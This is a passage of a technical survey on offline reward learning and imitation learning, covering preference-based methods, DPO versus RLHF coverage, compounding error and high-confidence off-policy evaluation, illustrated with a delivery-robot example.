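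Suppose c is 2 and two fitted models predict 2 and 3.5 near-collisions for policy A. On average, policy A appears to be worth 14 − 2 × 2.75 = 8.5, slightly more than the demonstrator's 8. The two models' values differ by 3, so a full penalty (λ_T = 1) lowers the estimate to 5.5, just below the true value of 6, and the robot keeps the demonstrator's policy. With λ_T below 1/6, it would switch to policy A. If both models leave out the speed on the previous stretch, both predict about 2 near-collisions, so there is almost no penalty and policy A appears to be worth about 10.

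Two methods from 2023 apply this caution to learning from demonstrations. CLARE builds it into the reward, while Zeng and colleagues subtract a penalty for model uncertainty when they train the policy within the reward-learning loop. Both can learn the dynamics from a large log of mediocre behaviour and the reward from a few expert episodes.

The penalty also changes which rewards fit. In the average model, the demonstrator's rejection of policy A implies 10 − c ≥ 14 − 2.75c, so c is at least 2.3. With a fixed penalty of 3 on policy A, this lower bound falls to 0.6, because the penalty already accounts for most of the demonstrator's reluctance. Under the true dynamics, the bound is 4/3. A reward fitted with a penalty can therefore be too lenient when used without one. Refitting with several penalties is worthwhile because it shows how much the reward depends on the penalty.

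### Choosing comparisons from the log

Comparisons suit a fixed dataset better than demonstrations do, because people can judge recordings made for any purpose. Shin and colleagues learn a reward from such comparisons with a method they call offline preference-based reward learning (OPRL).

1. Cut the log into clips and form random pairs.
2. Fit several reward networks to the answers collected so far.
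3. Ask about the pair with the most disagreement. If a fraction p of the networks prefers the first clip, the disagreement is p(1 − p).
4. Add the answer and repeat.
5. Score every logged transition with the learned reward.
6. Train a policy on the scored log with an offline reinforcement learning algorithm.

The log does not have to contain the behaviour people want. In one test, the log showed a simulated robot travelling between random points in an open square. One of the paper's authors preferred clips that moved counter-clockwise, and the trained policy circled the square indefinitely, although no recording showed a complete circuit. In another test, the log held 1,000 episodes of random pushes on a cart with a hinged pole. On average, the pole was upright and in view for 23 of 200 steps in the log and for 111 after training. Both results depend on joining parts of different recordings,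 so the log must contain every part of the desired behaviour.

Shin and colleagues also found that many standard benchmarks can't be used to tell whether a learned reward is any good. They gave every transition the same reward and trained with advantage-weighted regression, which copies logged actions but gives more weight to those with better outcomes. On a log from a moderately good half-cheetah, the policy scored 3,984, compared with 4,096 with the true reward. On a similar log for a one-legged hopper, the constant reward did slightly better than the true one. When all rewards are zero, this algorithm is the same as behavioural cloning, which does well if the logged behaviour is good. In a maze where the log recorded trips to random destinations, the constant reward did badly, scoring 30.5 against 134.6 for the true reward. Anyone testing a learned reward on a log should therefore run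 the same algorithm with a constant reward as a control.

On the two maze tasks where the reward mattered, choosing pairs by disagreement got 93.5% and 86.4% of the way from a random policy's score to that of a policy trained on the true reward. Random pairs got 78.2% and 71.6%. The paper concludes that disagreement beat random choice on all five selected tasks, but its results show the opposite for a traffic-merging task, where disagreement got 89.0% and random pairs got 110.1%. These figures are averages over three runs with scripted answers. In a pilot study, six people taught the maze and circling tasks successfully, though each first had to answer 100 random questions to create a pool for the method to choose from.

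Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, criticize this way of choosing questions. The networks may disagree about clips that have nothing to do with the best policy. For the robot, finding out whether c is 2 or 3 doesn't change which of the three policies is best, but finding out whether it is 3 or 5 does. OPRIDE therefore trains a value function V_i for each reward network and picks the clips X and Y that maximize

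|(V_i(X) − V_j(X)) − (V_i(Y) − V_j(Y))|.

It also applies pessimism in an unusual way, by lowering the discount factor where the value estimates disagree most. Doubtful rewards far in the future then count for little. A reward ten steps away keeps 90% of its weight when γ is 0.99 but only 6% when γ is 0.75.

With ten comparisons per task, OPRIDE averaged 65.3 on ten robot-arm tasks, compared with 30.4 for OPRL and 57.0 for an earlier method that also chooses questions to help find the best policy. On six maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, the scores were 56.8, 27.1 and 52.8, respectively. OPRL's scores look weak beside the paper's results for training with a reward of zero everywhere.

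| Robot-arm task | Zero reward | OPRL, ten comparisons | OPRIDE, ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 57.5 | 10.6 | 59.1 |
| Push around a wall | 81.9 | 7.4 | 102.2 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 6.8 | 78.5 |

On these tasks, a reward learned from ten poorly chosen comparisons was much worse than no reward. On the simple push task, even OPRIDE did barely better than a zero reward.

If someone has already ranked the recordings, a reward can be learned without asking people further questions. *TROFI* (2025) learns a reward from ranked trajectories with T-REX, uses it to score the logged data, and then trains a policy with TD3+BC, an offline algorithm that trains the policy to choose high-value actions while keeping it close to the logged ones.

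### Asking about simulated behaviour

A log may contain no pair of clips that would show which reward function is right. Pace and colleagues' method, Sim-OPRL, therefore shows people rollouts from a model fitted to the log.

1. Train five transition models on different resamples of the log. Average them to get T̂ and use their disagreement as u_T.
2. Train five reward models on the preferences collected so far.
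3. For each reward model R̃, train a policy in T̂ to maximize R̃ − λ_T·u_T. Each of these policies could be the best one, given what the data leave open.
4. Run each policy ten times in T̂. From the rollouts of different policies, choose the pair whose predicted preference varies most between reward models.
5. Ask a person which rollout is better, add the answer and return to step 2. To save computing, Pace and colleagues collected answers in batches of 4 or 100.
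6. When the budget runs out, train the final policy on R̂ − λ_R·u_R − λ_T·u_T.

The method is optimistic about rewards, since step 3 assumes each plausible reward is correct and looks for behaviour that would score very well under it. It is pessimistic about dynamics, so it avoids questions about behaviour that the fitted model can't predict. With the robot's two models and a fixed penalty of 3, policy A is the best of the three only if c is below 0.6. Once the preferences rule out those values, the remaining questions concern only the demonstrator's policy and policy B.

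### The two-term error bound

Pace and colleagues analyse both ways of choosing questions. When the clips come from the log, as in OPRL, they prove that with probability 1 − δ

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ H·R_max·C_T·√(c_T·log(H·N_T/δ) / N_o) + 2ακ·C_R·√(c_R·log(N_R/δ) / N_p).

The first term comes from errors in the transition model and shrinks as the number of logged transitions, N_o, grows. The second comes from errors in the reward and shrinks as the number of preferences, N_p, grows. H is the episode length, N_T and N_R measure how many different transition models and rewards the learner considers, and c_T and c_R are constants. α is 1 for random pairs and at most 1 for pairs chosen by disagreement.

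C_T and C_R measure how poorly the log covers the best policy. C_T is large when the best policy visits states and actions where the log leaves the transitions uncertain. C_R is large when the plausible rewards differ much more on the best policy's trajectories than on the logged ones.

Halving the reward term takes four times as many preferences, and no number of preferences reduces the transition term. If the aim is to come within ε of the best policy and the transition model alone costs ε_T, the number of preferences grows as 1/(ε − ε_T)². With ε = 20, a log that costs 15 points therefore requires four times as many answers as one that costs 10. (Pace and colleagues also give an example in which errors in the two models happen to cancel, so ε_T is not a strict minimum.)

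For Sim-OPRL, the transition term is the same, but the reward term no longer contains C_R or α. The simulated rollouts come from policies that might be optimal, so the preferences cover the relevant behaviour even if the log contains no such trajectories.

The bound shows how errors shrink, but nobody could use its value to approve a policy. κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over the possible differences in total reward, where σ is the logistic function. If totals can differ by 10, as they easily can for the robot, κ is about 22,000. Nobody can calculate C_T or C_R from the log, because they depend on the true dynamics and the best policy.

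Both proofs also rely on a doubtful inference, that if each plausible reward has a small average error over the pairs, then the largest disagreement on each pair is also small on average. Suppose there are 100 pairs and 100 plausible rewards, each completely wrong about a different pair and right about the rest. Each reward's average error is 1%, yet every pair has a reward that gets it completely wrong. The reward term probably needs an extra factor for the complexity of the reward class.

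### OPRL and Sim-OPRL compared

The experiments measured how many preferences each method needed to score within 20 points of the best policy on a 0-to-100 scale. The last column is for a method that is allowed to run policies in the real environment.

| Task | OPRL, pairs chosen by disagreement | Sim-OPRL | With the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small star-shaped problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Grid world | 66 | 49 | 32 |
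| Four-room maze | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Half-cheetah, log of random actions | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Simulated sepsis treatment | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The largest gain was on the star-shaped problem, which Pace and colleagues designed to illustrate the difference. Every logged trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing two of them shows little about how bad it is, whereas a simulated rollout can avoid that state.

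For sepsis, using the real environment reduced the number of questions by two thirds, even though the log had 10,000 episodes of nearly optimal treatment. Some of that advantage comes from new data on the dynamics, which preferences cannot provide.

With a fixed budget of 30 preferences, the offline methods OPRL and Sim-OPRL scored similarly on three half-cheetah logs. OPRL scored 47, 63 and 72, from the worst log to the best, and Sim-OPRL scored 49, 69 and 80, with overlapping error ranges. The quality of the log mattered more than the choice between these two methods. But on the star-shaped problem, a log of purely optimal behaviour made both the dynamics and the reward hard to learn, because it repeated the same actions.

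Removing the pessimism about dynamics from either the simulated rollouts or the final policy made Sim-OPRL worse. All the answers to preference queries came from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to simulated clips. The paper mentions a practical advantage in medicine, where experts could judge synthetic patients instead of real records.

### What people judge when the model is wrong

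*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze whose fitted model lets the agent pass through a wall. Someone who sees a three-step route through the wall and a seven-step route around it may reasonably prefer the shorter one, since arriving sooner is better. But if the policy then trains in the same model, the learned reward encourages it to use a route that doesn't exist.

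A person who notices the error might reject the clip because it is impossible, and the learned reward would then wrongly penalize arriving early. The instructions should therefore separate the question of which outcome would be better if it happened from the question of whether it could happen.

RENEW uses answers about realism to repair the model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the total reward of a clip with the log-probability that the model assigns to its transitions:

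P(X judged more realistic than Y) = logistic(Σ_X log T̂(s′ | s, a) − Σ_Y log T̂(s′ | s, a)).

Such answers carry little information. On the puzzle game Sokoban, a million of them gave about the same error as 1,000 observed transitions. They are more useful for correcting a model that is already fairly good. On 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 answers raised accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2% when the questions were concentrated where the models' predictions differed, compared with 93.2% when the questions were spread evenly. A script with access to the true dynamics generated all the answers.

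Bhamidipaty and colleagues aim only at obvious violations, but many important errors are not obvious. If the robot's model predicts 2 near-collisions for policy A instead of 4, every clip it generates may look realistic. Only the frequency is wrong, and people can't see that in a single pair of clips.

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tested simulated clips with real users on a car-racing game. Their method, DROPJ, first fits a model to recorded drives. A person then drives inside the model for a few minutes, with crashes allowed, and compares clips from these drives. This takes less computing than earlier methods, which searched for informative clips by optimization.

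Users also give a reason for each preference. The target probability in the Bradley–Terry loss can then be 1 if the rejected clip was unsafe and 0.75 otherwise. With a target of 0.75, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by log 3, about 1.1, while with a target of 1 it keeps falling as the difference grows. Kazantzidis and colleagues report that using these reasons can make the deployed agent significantly safer, though performance or other aspects of safety sometimes get worse.

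### Policies without an explicit reward

Some methods go straight from comparisons to a policy. Contrastive preference learning, by Hejna and colleagues, starts from the regret model of preferences. In the maximum-entropy model with noise scale α, the amount by which an action falls short of the state's value is V(s) − Q(s, a) = −α·log π(a | s). Substituting this into the regret formula, and leaving out discounting, gives

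P(X preferred to Y) = logistic(α·Σ_X log π(a | s) − α·Σ_Y log π(a | s)).

Fitting this formula is ordinary classification on logged clips. It doesn't need a reward or a transition model, and there is no control problem to solve. If people prefer a careful stretch to a fast one 82% of the time and α is 1, the policy will drive carefully on 82% of such stretches. With α = 0.1, it will almost always drive carefully.

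Direct preference optimization has the same form, but replaces log π(a | s) with log [π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)], where π₀ is the policy before training. This discourages large changes from π₀. The method is mainly used for language models, where a whole response counts as one action and the compared responses may come from a fixed dataset or from the current model.

Inverse preference learning (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) learns action values instead of a reward function. Any set of action values implies a reward, r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ·E[V(s′)], and the method inserts this expression into the usual Bradley–Terry model. It estimates the expectation from the logged next states.

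These methods avoid the errors that come from fitting a reward and then optimizing it in a separate step, but they still rely on assumptions about people. Contrastive preference learning assumes that people consider later consequences when they judge a clip. If they judge only what happens in the clip, the robot's policy will ignore how moving fast in one stretch makes the next more dangerous.

The lack of an explicit reward also causes problems later. The policy's probabilities depend on both what people want and how the environment behaves, so if the robot moves to a busier depot, there is no separate reward to use for retraining. Nobody can check whether the penalty for near-collisions is reasonable, or use the result to score a different log. Without a distribution over c to multiply by a policy's feature expectations, we also cannot bound the policy's value. Inverse preference learning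 is affected least, because its implied reward can be recovered wherever the log shows what follows an action. Yang and colleagues keep an explicit reward in OPRIDE so that they can use established offline algorithms.

### Choosing a method

Before collecting any feedback, it helps to clone the logged behaviour and to train an offline algorithm with a constant reward. If either performs well enough, learning a reward may not be worth the effort. Otherwise, the choice of method depends on what the log contains and what feedback people can give.

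| Situation | Start with | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations, few actions, each tried in most kinds of state | Choice frequencies or SCIRL; AVRIL if the spread of rewards matters | Does the recorded state include everything that affects the next one? |
| A few good demonstrations and a large, varied log | A fitted model with a penalty, as in CLARE | Does the reward change much with the size of the penalty? |
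| A varied log whose recordings someone has ranked | TROFI | Does the log contain all the parts of the desired behaviour? |
| A varied log and people who can compare clips | OPRL; OPRIDE if they can answer only a few questions | Does the learned reward beat a constant one? |
| No informative pairs in the log, but a model that predicts held-out transitions well | Sim-OPRL, or DROPJ if a person can operate the model | Can people mark a clip as impossible? |
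| Comparisons only, stable conditions, no plan to reuse or inspect the reward | Contrastive preference learning | Did people consider what happens after the clip? |

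## How much a simulator helps compared with a fixed dataset

Without a simulator, learning from demonstrations takes extra recordings as episodes get longer, and learning from comparisons requires data that contains a wide enough range of behaviour.

### Compounding error

A policy trained by behavioural cloning can make a mistake that takes it to a state the demonstrator never visited. It was not trained on such states, so it is likely to make more mistakes, a problem called compounding error.

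Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short calculation of the cost. Suppose the clone makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and earns nothing after its first one. In an episode of H steps, the first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs the remaining H − t + 1 steps. The expected loss is therefore

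Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1)(H − t + 1) ≤ εH².

For example, suppose a clone of the delivery robot's operator misses a turn on one stretch in 1,000 and is then lost for the rest of the episode. On average, it loses 0.055 stretches per episode when episodes have ten stretches and 4.9 when they have 100, so the loss grows 89-fold when episodes are ten times as long. If the robot always found its way back after one stretch, the average losses would be only 0.01 and 0.1.

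### How rollouts reduce the loss

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, explain what a simulator changes. They study the imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's value J(π_E) minus the learner's value J(π). The true reward is unknown, so they consider every candidate reward f with values between −1 and 1. The gap is at most

max over f of { E_demonstrator[Σ f(s, a)] − E_π[Σ f(s, a)] }.

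If the difference averages at most ε per step for every f, the gap is at most εH. Estimating the second expectation requires running the learner's policy, as GAIL, the adversarial method described earlier, does.

Without rollouts, the gap can be written differently:

J(π_E) − J(π) = E_demonstrator[Σ (Q^π(s, a) − E_{b∼π}[Q^π(s, b)])].

Q^π(s, a) is the expected total reward if the learner takes over after action a. Every state in this formula comes from the recordings, so a log is enough to compare the learner's actions with the demonstrator's. But Q^π can be as large as H, because one action can affect all later rewards. An error of ε relative to that range reduces the total reward by up to εH at each of H steps, so the bound becomes εH², the same as for behavioural cloning.

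An example with a cliff shows that the difference is real. A wrong first action sends the learner over the edge, where it stays until the episode ends. Suppose H is 100 and a clone makes this mistake in 10% of episodes but is otherwise perfect. On the recorded states, it disagrees with the demonstrator only at the first step, and only 10% of the time, so its average disagreement over all 100 steps is 0.1%. But it loses about ten steps of reward per episode on average. In a simulator, the clone spends about 10% of all steps at the bottom of the cliff, where the demonstrator never goes. To reduce that mismatch to 0.1%, the learner must reduce its chance of falling to 0.1%.

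The better bound comes with a harder search problem, the exponential one that the resets described earlier were designed to avoid.

Rajaraman and colleagues ask whether a better offline algorithm could avoid the quadratic loss. They let the demonstrator follow a different rule at each step. With |S| states and N demonstrations, every algorithm then loses at least about |S|H²/N on some problem, and cloning achieves this rate when the demonstrator is deterministic. Letting the learner practise for N episodes and ask the demonstrator what to do in each state does not improve the worst case.

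Knowing the transition probabilities does improve it. The paper's algorithm, MIMIC-MD, copies the demonstrator in some of the recorded states. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that bring its distribution of states as close as possible to the demonstrator's. Its loss is at most about

min{ H·√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N }.

The second term is smaller than the offline rate by a factor of √H, which is 10 for a 100-step episode. No algorithm can do better than about |S|H/N. These rates ignore constants, and the improvement applies only to deterministic demonstrators. For demonstrators who act partly at random, Rajaraman and colleagues do not prove a better upper bound with known transitions than without them.

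### Cloning with log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the usual analysis exaggerates the penalty for working offline. They study cloning with log loss, which chooses the policy that minimizes

−Σ log π(a | s)

over all recorded steps. This is the same as choosing the policy under which the recorded action sequences are most probable.

Their proof for a deterministic demonstrator looks at whole episodes. Imagine that the clone and the demonstrator start in the same state and that chance events turn out the same for both. Until they first disagree, they visit the same states. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control, so the demonstrator's episodes are enough to measure it. A disagreement can cost at most R, the largest possible total reward. With n demonstrations and a set Π of candidate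 policies, the gap is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

8R·log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, this is 8.5% of R, whether an episode has ten steps or 10,000. If the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to H, as it does with a simulator.

This is consistent with the bound of εH² because ε can depend on H. If a clone made independent mistakes at every step, it would disagree with longer recordings more often, and fitting would rule it out. However, this argument holds only under several conditions.

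- The same rule, or at least the same parameters, must apply throughout the episode. If every step needs its own rule, log|Π| grows with H and the quadratic loss returns. This is the case that Rajaraman and colleagues analyse.
- The candidate policies must include the demonstrator's. If the best candidate still makes mistakes at an average rate of ε per step, the guarantee can again contain a term of RHε.
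- The demonstrator must be deterministic. For random demonstrators with rewards at every step, the number of demonstrations can grow with H², and interaction does not improve the worst case.

The formula also gives no useful guarantee for a deterministic demonstrator with continuous actions. A clone that steers 0.01 degrees differently disagrees at every step, so the chance of ever disagreeing is 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) constructs a problem where the error grows at least as fast as (1 + γ/2)^t, where t is the step number and γ is a constant, which is much worse than quadratic growth.

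In Foster and colleagues' experiments on a simulated walker, which also has continuous actions, the clone's loss did not depend on episode length. In the Atari game BeamRider, the loss fell slightly as episodes got longer. It did grow with length in a task where the clone had to close sequences of brackets, and a measure of the complexity of the expert's network grew too. In every experiment, the clone could represent the expert's policy because the two had the same network architecture, which is impossible to arrange when the demonstrator is human.

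When the conditions hold, interaction cannot slow the growth with H in the worst case, even if the learner knows the dynamics, but it can still help in particular problems. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step example where the expert's first action is very hard to predict but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. An offline learner has to learn the complicated first action, while a learner that can practise and ask the expert only has to learn the correction.

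### What the comparisons must cover

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) studies the corresponding problem for comparisons in language models, where the state is the prompt. People compare responses from π₀, the model before preference training. Training then aims to maximize the reward minus β times the KL divergence from π₀.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains only on the fixed comparisons. The alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward to the same comparisons and then trains the model on its own fresh responses. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, which means that

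π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ≤ C

for every policy π, prompt x and response y.

This is very demanding for long responses. Suppose one response is a whole ten-stretch episode of the delivery robot, and the demonstrator, π₀, drives fast on 30% of stretches. Both actions are then common in the log, but a policy that always drives fast makes the all-fast episode 1/0.3^10, or about 170,000, times as likely as it is in the log, so C must be at least that large.

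Without global coverage, DPO can assign probability to responses that nobody has compared. Suppose there are three possible responses, and π₀ produces only the first two. DPO treats β·log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of response y, up to a constant. If β is 0.1 and training underestimates the rewards of the first two responses by 0.01 each, their probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1), or about 0.9, and the third response gets the remaining 10%. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example in which a policy minimizes the DPO loss while giving 90% probability to a response that π₀ never produces. It also shows that PPO, a standard algorithm for the reinforcement learning step, would not produce this policy.

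RLHF avoids this failure because it calculates the KL penalty on the model's own responses. If the model starts giving the third response, that response appears in the samples and the penalty becomes very large. When learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the final policy's divergence from π₀ is at most 2R′/β, so the comparisons only have to cover policies within that distance.

The benefit depends heavily on β. Suppose R′ is 1 for the robot. With β = 4, the divergence is at most 0.5. A policy with the same chance of driving fast on every stretch can then raise that chance from 30% to about 45%, and the largest ratio of its probabilities to the log's is about 58. With β = 0.1, the limit is 20, which does not exclude the always-fast policy, whose divergence is 12.

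In both cases, the loss is at most proportional to C·√ε, where ε is the reward's mean squared error on the data and C is the relevant coverage limit. If the comparisons cover everything well, DPO's guarantee is about as good as the other. Explicit pessimism can weaken the coverage requirement further, so that the data need to cover only the best policy, as in Pace and colleagues' error bound. According to Song and colleagues, the earlier pessimistic algorithm with this guarantee is computationally intractable.

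### A learned model as a halfway case

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* tests a case between an exact simulator and a fixed log. With its method, MoP-RL, the robot collects its own data but needs less of it.

1. The robot explores without a reward, either at random or by seeking unfamiliar states.
2. A network learns to predict how each action changes the state.
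3. A clone of a few demonstrations runs inside this model with different amounts of noise. As in D-REX, the less noisy runs count as better, and these rankings give a first version of the reward.
4. To choose an action, the planner samples many action sequences, predicts their outcomes and keeps those with the highest learned reward. It samples new sequences close to these and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan and then plans again.
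5. A person compares some of the predicted trajectories, chosen for information gain, and the program refits the reward.

The planner produces the trajectories for step 5 anyway. Trajectories from its early rounds are varied, and those from its last rounds show what the robot would do under the current reward, so the person can correct a bad reward before the robot acts on it. Several users can also share one dynamics model while teaching different rewards.

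Planning with a learned model often reduces the number of interactions needed with the environment even when the reward is known, so better comparisons probably account for only part of MoP-RL's reduction. Unlike a learner with a fixed log, MoP-RL can also collect more data where its model is poor.

Unlabelled transitions can help even if nobody generates rollouts from them. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) first train a network to learn a representation of states and actions that reflects the environment's dynamics, then build the reward on that representation. On three simulated walking and running tasks, 50 comparisons worked as well as 500 did with existing methods. A log also contains many unlabelled transitions, so the same idea may help there.

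### Fresh samples and fresh labels

With language models, researchers can study fresh samples separately from fresh labels. A model can generate new responses at any time, but new human judgements take time and money. Researchers use the word "online" for both fresh samples and fresh labels, which makes many comparisons hard to interpret.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared offline and online training using the same loss function for both. The offline version trained on a fixed set of compared responses, while the online version trained on pairs that the current model had just generated. A preference model fitted to the original comparisons judged the new pairs, so the online version received no new human labels.

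Online training generally performed better than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model on all four datasets (summarization, chat, helpfulness and harmlessness). It also reached a higher peak. The differences were larger for summarization and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so tuning is unlikely to explain online training's advantage. However, a separate preference model made the final judgments, and the experiments did not use the best language models of the time.

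Fresh samples helped, which is surprising because the preference model contained no new information about people. Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data explained it convincingly, and larger policies did not remove it. The offline policies were better than the online ones at telling which of two responses was preferred but worse at generating good responses. Offline training improved when its data came from a distribution close to the starting model's, as the data does at the beginning of online training.

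One explanation is that a reward can be easier to learn than a policy. For the robot, a learner only has to estimate c from the comparisons, and can then use the simulator to find the best action on every stretch. A method that learns the policy directly has to infer all those actions from the comparisons. Foster and colleagues prove a related result for demonstrations. They construct problems where the expert's behaviour is arbitrarily hard to copy but its action values are easy to optimize. Supplying those values helps a learner that can interact with the environment, but not one restricted to the recordings.

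Song and colleagues tested an even smaller change. Their method, HyPO, adds fresh responses to DPO but uses them only to calculate the KL penalty, so no person or reward model has to judge them. On a summarization task, this raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2% to 46.4% for a model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The divergence from the reference model fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. PPO still had a higher win rate. On general chat, HyPO beat DPO on both benchmarks, but on one of them it only matched the model before preference training (8.09 against 8.10).

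Earlier experiments with games show what fresh labels add.

| Comparison | What the better-supplied learner received | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HyPO against DPO | Fresh responses without any judgement | Win rate 4 to 6 points higher |
| Tang and colleagues' online and offline training | Fresh responses judged by a model of the old comparisons | Better performance at the same divergence |
| Christiano and colleagues' agents in Pong | Labels throughout training instead of only at the start | No endless rallies |
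| Ibarz and colleagues' Atari agents | A reward that kept changing with new labels instead of a frozen one | Much better scores in three games |

In the two Atari comparisons, both learners had unlimited fresh rollouts, so the difference came from the labels. Fresh samples help a policy better optimize its reward, but they cannot correct that reward. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, both versions eventually got worse with more training. The 2026 experiments by Aouad and colleagues suggested that collecting more comparisons of the same kind may also be a slow way to correct the reward. New labels are probably most useful on responses that the current model produces and the old data lack.

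### When a simulator does not help

A simulator adds little if the log already covers the behaviour we want. In experiments by Swamy and colleagues, cloning matched the expert's performance on simulated robots once it had enough demonstrations. But on the half-cheetah, a method that used rollouts needed far fewer demonstrations. The robot's operator is also easy to copy. With 100 recorded episodes, or 1,000 stretches, the estimated chance of driving fast has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. At c = 2, an error that large changes the policy's value by less than 0.02.

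A poor simulator can bring back the quadratic loss. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward of up to 1, and the simulator's transition probabilities are wrong by δ at each step. Each error can affect all the remaining rewards, so the simulator's estimate of a policy's value can be off by up to about δH²/2. In an episode of 100 steps, an error of 0.1% per step can shift the estimate by as much as five steps of reward.

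Even an exact simulator can do harm if the reward is wrong. The earlier reward that ignored every near-collision after the second led to policy A, the worst of the three policies. Cloning the log would instead have given the demonstrator's policy, which was the best.

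## Why a learned reward does not give high-confidence evaluation from logged data

Cloning the demonstrator's policy is a cautious choice because the log shows how well that policy performs. Any other policy requires high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which uses the demonstrator's logged episodes to compute a lower bound on the new policy's value. The bound holds with a chosen probability, usually 95%. A learned reward is only one input to this calculation.

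### Weighting the logged returns

*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents the best-known method. It requires a log that contains the true rewards and the behaviour policy's probability of choosing each action.

1. Add up the rewards in each episode, and rescale the totals so that the lowest possible total is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Multiply each total by the episode's importance weight, w = Π π(a_t | s_t) / π_b(a_t | s_t), where π is the evaluation policy and π_b the behaviour policy.
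3. Average the weighted totals over all n episodes.
4. Subtract a concentration term, chosen so that the average exceeds the true value by more than this amount with a probability of at most δ.

The first three steps are ordinary importance sampling. An episode's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the weight, and the method needs no model of the environment. On average, the weighted total equals the value of the evaluation policy:

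Σ P_b(τ) · [P_π(τ) / P_b(τ)] · R(τ) = Σ P_π(τ) · R(τ) = V(π),

where R(τ) is the rescaled total of episode τ.

The rescaling requires the behaviour policy to have some chance of taking every action that the evaluation policy might take. If it never takes one of them, episodes containing that action are missing from the log and contribute nothing to the estimate. Thomas and colleagues point out that because rescaled totals can't be negative, the estimate is then too low on average, so a lower bound computed from it is still valid.

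For the delivery robot's policy A, each fast stretch multiplies the weight by 0.9/0.3 = 3, and each careful stretch multiplies it by 0.1/0.7 = 1/7. An episode with five fast stretches gets a weight of 0.014, and one with nine gets about 2,800.

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, describe two common variants. Per-decision importance sampling uses the fact that a reward can't depend on later actions. It multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to that step:

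Σ_t r_t · Π_{i ≤ t} π(a_i | s_i) / π_b(a_i | s_i).

This is also unbiased and varies less. Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, varies less too but is biased towards the behaviour policy's value. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return. As the log grows, the estimate moves from the behaviour policy's value towards the evaluation policy's.

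### From an average to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest concentration term, b·√(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where b is the largest possible weighted return. The empirical Bernstein bound also uses the sample variance, s²:

√(2s²·ln(2/δ) / n) + 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The largest possible value, b, now matters less because the formula divides it by about n instead of √n, but it can still be enormous. Thomas and colleagues tested the bounds on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, using 100,000 episodes of up to 20 steps. The largest weighted return in the data was about 316, and the largest possible one was over a billion.

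They choose a cap and replace every weighted return above it with the cap. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the policy's value. The cap then replaces b in the formula. It must be low enough to keep the concentration term small without discarding too much of the return. In the car example, the best cap was around 100.

| Method | 95% lower bound (sample average 0.191) |
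|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein without a cap | −129,703 |
| Anderson's inequality, which depends on the largest observed value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with a cap | 0.154 |

The proof requires that the cap not depend on the data used to compute the bound. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose the cap with a twentieth of the episodes and compute the bound with the rest. Brunskill (2019) describes the same method in *Lecture 15*, but uses a fifth of the data to choose the cap.

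They also tested the method on web advertising, in a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. In each episode, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times. The existing policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per episode and the new one 0.086, about 12% more. It took two million episodes to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and the lower bound on its clicks per episode was then only 0.077. With five million episodes, the bound was 0.0803.

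These conditions were favourable because the clicks were the true reward and the software that chose the advertisements could record the probability of each choice. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can also collect two million episodes fairly quickly, which a hospital can't.

### Policy A when the penalty is exactly right

Suppose reward learning has succeeded completely and the operator knows that c is 2. The log contains 1,000 of the demonstrator's episodes, and the question is whether the operator can use them to show that policy A is worth at least a given amount.

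The effective sample size gives a quick answer. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) uses the standard formula,

(Σw)² / Σw².

If all the weights are equal, this is the number of episodes. If one weight is much larger than the rest, it is close to 1. In a very large log the weights average 1, so the effective sample size is about n divided by the mean squared weight. For one decision, the mean squared weight is

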